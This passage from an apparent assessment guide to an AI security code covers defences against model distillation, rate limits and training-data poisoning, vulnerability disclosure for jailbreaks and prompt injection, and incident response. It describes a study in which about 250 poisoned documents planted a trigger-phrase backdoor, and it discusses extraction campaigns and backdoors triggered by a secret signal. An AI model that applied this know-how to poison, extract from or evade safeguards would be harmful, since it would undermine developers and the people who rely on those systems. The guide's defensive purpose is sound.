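In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave "early evidence" that new methods had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extracted, measured in tokens, by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's equivalent figure of "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

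The new defences have three parts, according to 许:

- **Limits on access to reasoning.** On its newest models, Anthropic stops API accounts created after 31 August 2026 from editing the earlier conversation on which the reasoning depends. Older models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- **A two-stage classifier**, a program that recognises attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. Its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it blocks by mistake, is under 0.1%.
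- **Penalties for persistence.** Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

The tighter limits for repeat offenders avoid the main problem with a uniform cap, because they never apply to most customers. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack.

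The 90 to 99% figure is good evidence that the controls disrupted the campaigns Anthropic knew about. But Anthropic can't count extraction it doesn't detect, and a copier can still train on final answers. Some copying may also have moved to other models. Anthropic had already seen Zhipu abandon an attempt to copy its Fable model and turn to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, because Zhipu's staff judged their safeguards to be weaker.

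A false-positive rate below 0.1% can still affect many people. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests come from distillers and the classifier catches them all. At a rate of 0.1%, it also blocks 999 legitimate requests, so about half of all blocked requests come from legitimate customers. Some developers also had to rewrite their software to fit the new rule on editing conversations. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Because distillers are paying customers, a Developer has a financial reason not to search hard for them.

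OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed in November. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. That is a large improvement, but even at a 0.2% success rate, providers still need to limit repeated attempts. Anthropic describes a lab that tried more than 12,000 different requests, most of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

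### Disputes about the harm

Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies to attribute the campaigns. It says it is highly confident, but it competes with the companies it accuses and has not published enough for outsiders to check the attributions. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

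Critics have questioned both the damage and the legal complaint. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the Interconnects newsletter's response to the February accusations, calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". Copying can greatly help a lab in an area where it has no training process of its own, but most distillation is "rather benign" work such as cleaning up existing data. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much capability a copier gained.

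LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks a trade secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current US law. It also says that not every breach of a provider's terms is "theft". It takes using false identities and evading access limits more seriously, because these could support civil or criminal claims.

A Developer has a duty under 6.2 however either argument is resolved, but the criticism is relevant to how strict the Developer's controls should be. A company whose model is only slightly better than a free alternative has little reason to impose identity checks on everyone.

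### Rate limits and poisoning

The Code's other reason for limiting queries is to slow down poisoning. This applies only where the Developer trains on what users send, because queries can't otherwise change the model's weights.

Where user input does feed training, an attacker may need to supply very little of it. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included malicious documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

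One account could submit 250 items in just over four minutes at 60 requests a minute, or in ten days at 26 a day, the average in the April to June campaign. The comparison is rough, because the researchers put their documents directly into the initial training data, whereas a Developer may discard or filter most user input. They also tested a fairly harmless behaviour, and other behaviours might take more documents. Even so, any rate limit that ordinary customers could tolerate would let an attacker submit 250 items.

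Controlling what enters the training set makes more sense. If the fraud company lets customers report fraudulent transactions through the API, it can cap the number of reports it uses from each customer and check a sample against confirmed cases. It should also test each retrained model before release. A cap of five reports per account would force an attacker to use 50 accounts, which is few compared with the 2026 campaigns, so checking the content of reports matters more than capping their number.

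### Evidence to ask for under 6.2

Sotiropoulos marks rate limits "not applicable" in the open-access scenario, which is sensible if the Developer only publishes the model for download. If the Developer also sells API access to a privately tuned version, 6.2 applies to that API and the tuning is worth protecting.

For an API that is in scope, an assessor should ask for:

- The part of the threat analysis that covers copying and poisoning, with an estimate of how many answers a copier would need. For a linear model that returns exact scores, the estimate should be d + 1.
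- The limits in force for each key, account and group of linked accounts, alongside the normal use of the largest legitimate customers. The assessor can exceed a limit from a test account to see whether it works.
- A calculation of how many accounts a copier would need under those limits, and what opening that many would involve.
- A sample API response, with a reason for returning each score, probability or piece of reasoning text.
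- Records of recent alerts, including the time from an account's first suspicious request to a decision. A Developer with no alerts at all should be able to show that its detection works, for example by running a simulated extraction across several accounts.
- The false-positive rate, how the Developer measured it, and how a customer can challenge a block.
- A statement of whether user input feeds training. If it does, the assessor should trace one item from the API to the training set and see which checks it passed.

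## Handling reported flaws, incidents and recovery

Outsiders find some flaws that an organisation's own tests miss, and need somewhere to report them. Provision 6.4 requires a published policy for such reports. Provision 6.5 requires plans for when someone exploits a flaw or the system fails in some other way.

### Writing the disclosure policy

For the fraud-detection company and the LLM provider, Sotiropoulos recommends ISO/IEC 29147:2018, the international standard for vulnerability disclosure. The standard lists required, recommended and optional elements of a disclosure policy, according to *Disclosure Policy Resources*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. For the chatbot, he recommends the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which is for organisations that have no process yet and includes a template policy. Whichever document it uses, an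 organisation must settle six things.

**Scope** covers which systems people may test and how. The NCSC's template bans destructive scanning and flooding a service with requests. For an AI system, the policy should also list the models and interfaces it covers and set how many queries a tester may send, because some AI flaws appear only after repeated attempts.

**The contact route** can be a dedicated email address or, preferably, a secure web form that accepts anonymous reports. The NCSC also recommends security.txt, a small file at a standard address on the organisation's website. It lists the contact, a link to the policy and an expiry date, ideally less than a year away. An assessor can check the file quickly, and an expired one is a sign that nobody maintains the process.

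**The time to acknowledge a report** is 48 hours in Sotiropoulos's open-access scenario. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reports) allows three business days. The NCSC's template allows five working days, with an initial assessment within ten. A small firm shouldn't promise 48 hours unless someone reads the mailbox at weekends.

Protection for good-faith researchers is the weakest part of the NCSC's template. It requires them to obey the law but doesn't include a promise not to sue them. Anthropic makes that promise, although it alone decides who acted in good faith. A firm that uses the template should consider adding a similar promise. The NCSC does advise against making people sign non-disclosure agreements.

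Official guidance differs on **deadlines for fixing flaws**. Sotiropoulos wants the policy to include them, while the NCSC says organisations needn't commit to any. A reasonable compromise is to set targets for ordinary software flaws and promise regular updates on flaws in a model, which may take much longer to fix.

**Publication** normally follows the fix. Under the NCSC's template, the organisation welcomes requests to publish once it has resolved the flaw, and Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation. Neither sets a date for publishing a flaw that never gets fixed, so an AI policy should set a date for reviewing whether to publish.

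### Flaws in a model's behaviour

Whether a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, counts as a vulnerability is best judged by what the attacker gains, because the Code covers attacks on AI systems and not the harm those systems do. A prompt that makes a hospital's chatbot reveal another patient's appointment exposes a security flaw, while one that makes it write malware probably falls outside 6.4. But Sotiropoulos includes jailbreaking in the incident plans for the chatbot and the LLM provider, so organisations that refuse reports of jailbreaks would miss early warnings of incidents those plans cover.

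Anthropic's bug bounty covers infrastructure and code, and the company directs reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations to a separate email address. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety programme in March alongside its security programme, and the two teams can pass reports to each other. The safety programme covers problems such as hijacked AI agents but excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI handles some of those through private programmes, one of which pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. Separate channels make sense because different staff fix each kind of problem, as long as a report sent to the wrong channel still reaches the right team.

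The NCSC and the AI Security Institute published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, in September 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report safeguard bypasses. They wanted a clear scope, an internal review before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* reports their advice that developers should first have mature security management, or they might mishandle the bypasses people report. A small firm therefore has good reason to get its basic policy working before inviting reports of jailbreaks.

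AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outsiders often have no way to report jailbreaks to developers, and that most existing channels impose overly broad non-disclosure agreements.

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a reported attack may fail when staff try it. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold filters out flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works 30% of the time, which is still dangerous. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

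A threshold also needs a stated number of trials. An attack that works half the time will succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of ten-attempt tests. The organisation's policy should therefore include a request for the number of attempts and successes, and the organisation should weigh the success rate against the damage one success would do.

**Flaws shared by several models.** The same attack may work on models from several companies. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that someone who discovers a shared flaw usually has to report it to each company separately, on forms with seven to 53 fields. They built a tool that can send one standard report to several developers and coordinating bodies. Their earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025),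 also described reporting as fragmented.

Disclosure policies can make this problem worse. Under the NCSC's template, researchers may communicate a flaw only by the means listed in the organisation's security.txt, which could stop them from warning another affected company. Anthropic lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations, and other policies that cover AI should too. System Operators also need to pass reports on to their suppliers. When a patient reports a flaw in a hospital's chatbot, for example, the flaw may come from the underlying model, which only the model's supplier can fix.

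Some flaws in a model cannot be patched. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but retraining a model may only make an attack less likely to work, so the organisation may have to rely on filters or limit what the model can access. In provision 3.2, DSIT requires Developers to tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve, and System Operators to tell End-users. The organisation should therefore record such a flaw as reduced but still open, and test it again on each new version of the model.

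### How many AI companies have a policy

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. Of these, 36% had no public reporting channel, 40% ran bug bounties, 16% had a policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact address. At most 56% could have met provision 6.4, because an address alone is not a policy. The true figure is lower, since ten vendors ran private programmes whose scope outsiders couldn't see.

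Only 48 of the companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among those that took a position on a given type of flaw, nine of ten accepted reports of model extraction and ten of 14 accepted prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. Only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted hallucinations. The reasons for excluding AI flaws included that they had no demonstrable security impact, couldn't be reproduced or couldn't be patched.

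Policies that mentioned AI were also better in other ways. About 67% offered researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% stated response times, compared with 31%. The companies that wrote them may have more developed security teams, so adding a paragraph on AI wouldn't necessarily bring the other improvements.

The sample came from the research firm Gartner's product lists and excluded companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. It therefore provides little evidence about System Operators such as hospitals and law firms, which have the same duty under 6.4.

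### The surge in AI-generated reports

A published policy is of little use if nobody has time to read the reports. curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, has had two different problems with these reports. Stenberg, who founded the project and is a lead developer, describes both problems in *The pressure* and earlier posts.

In 2025, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%, so the team had to check more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, compared with six or seven before. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

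From about March, the reports were much better but also more frequent. curl received more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, and at one point had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, a project record. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them. Dropping the reward may have deterred junk reports, but it didn't add staff to fix real flaws.

Other programmes came under similar pressure:

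- Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies, saw submissions more than quadruple during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.
- The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, paused its payouts. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes the bounty platform HackerOne as saying that the balance between finding flaws and fixing them had shifted. Node.js, one of the projects affected, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.
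- Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme on 1 October, as Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports. It blamed automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027. It directed researchers to its other programmes.

Ending rewards for reported flaws doesn't breach provision 6.4, because neither the provision nor the NCSC's template includes payment. Closing the only reporting channel would be much harder to justify.

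A better first step is to ask for stronger evidence. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of each flaw and may close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical. Google now favours reports with concrete proof and, ideally, a suggested fix, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. When Anthropic reports flaws that its own AI tools find in other people's software, it aims to have a person review the reports and to send them no faster than maintainers can handle. The Open Source Security Foundation is preparing policy templates and guidance on AI-assisted reports, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

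As well as reading the published policy, an assessor should check how many reports are open, how old the oldest is and how long the organisation took to answer the last ten. The assessor can test whether the contact route works by sending a harmless test report, agreed with management in advance.

### When to start an incident investigation

An incident plan needs a trigger and ways to contain the damage, find the cause and restore normal service. In Sotiropoulos's fraud-detection example, a 20% spike in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team isolates recent training data, finds skewed entries and returns to an earlier model.

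He doesn't say what period the 20% covers or what it is measured against. To test the idea with invented figures, suppose the model flags an average of 500 transactions a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the count varies) of 60. A 20% rise takes the count to 600, about 1.67 standard deviations above the mean (100 ÷ 60). If the counts follow a normal distribution, they will exceed 600 on about 5% of harmless days. That gives about 17 false alarms a year, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

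The company can instead decide how many false alarms it can tolerate, then compare how quickly different triggers would detect a real problem. The last column below assumes that an attack has raised the daily average to 600 without changing the standard deviation.

| Trigger | False alarms per year | Average days to detect the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One day above 600 | 17 | 2 |
| One day above 680 (three standard deviations) | 0.5 | 11 |
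| Two days in a row above 600 | 0.8 | 6 |

The two-days-in-a-row trigger is probably the best of these. It causes almost as few false alarms as the 680 trigger and detects the attack in about half the time. But the calculation treats each day as independent, and real fraud counts may cluster around paydays and holidays. Before adopting a trigger, the company should run it on last year's counts to see how often it would have gone off.

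All three triggers miss the attack a fraudster is most likely to want, which is poisoning the model so that it lets fraud through. This makes the number of flagged transactions fall, so the company should investigate unusual drops too. It can also run the same set of known frauds through the model every day. Customers' spending can't affect that result, so a sudden change points to the model or the software around it. This test would still miss a model that ignores fraud only when a transaction contains a secret signal.

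### Containing the damage and finding the cause

Once the alarm goes off, the fraud company should stop retraining, preserve the logs and send high-risk transactions to human reviewers. For the chatbot company, Sotiropoulos suggests switching to a second model provider or a local model, or to scripted answers if neither is available. Both companies need to test their substitutes beforehand, because a backup provider that has never received the chatbot's instructions may not work during an incident.

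The plan should name someone who can take these steps at any hour. The Hugging Face breach unfolded over a weekend, so waiting for a meeting on Monday would have been too slow. The plan should also list contacts at other companies, since OpenAI took until the next day to connect its own incident with that breach.

To find the cause, the team has to work out when the model went wrong. If any of 16 saved versions might be the first bad one, the team can test a version in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the first bad version, and repeat. Four tests are enough, provided that the test reliably detects the fault and every later version has it too. The team can then compare the data behind the first bad version with the data behind the one before it. This depends on good records, which is one reason provision 2.3 requires Developers to keep an audit trail of models, datasets and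 prompts.

### Restoring a known good state

Provision 6.5 requires a recovery plan, but provision 5.3.1 only recommends that System Operators ensure they can restore a "known good state". An organisation could therefore have a recovery plan without a clean model to return to. DSIT may have chosen the weaker wording because restoration isn't always possible. A model that learns continuously may have absorbed bad data gradually, and Sotiropoulos accepts that a company may have to train a new one.

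The duty to test the plan partly closes this gap, since a realistic test would reveal a missing or broken backup. Keeping only the latest backup is risky, because poisoned data may have entered training months before anyone noticed. The company should keep several older versions, each with its training data and settings. A chatbot company can back up its prompts, documents and configuration, but it can't restore a model that its supplier has withdrawn.

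Before the earlier model goes back into service, the team should:

1. Confirm that the file's hash matches the approved version in the registry.
2. Run the test that exposed the fault, along with the usual accuracy and security tests.
3. Check whether the earlier version has flaws that a later one fixed.
4. Test it on recent kinds of fraud, which it may never have seen in training.
5. Remove the bad data and block its source before retraining starts again.

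The fraud company should keep some human review in place until the restored model has run normally for a while.

For 6.5, an assessor should ask for the record of the last exercise, including how long each step took and what the organisation changed afterwards. If the exercise was only a discussion, the assessor can ask the team to restore an older model in a test environment and run the checks on it.
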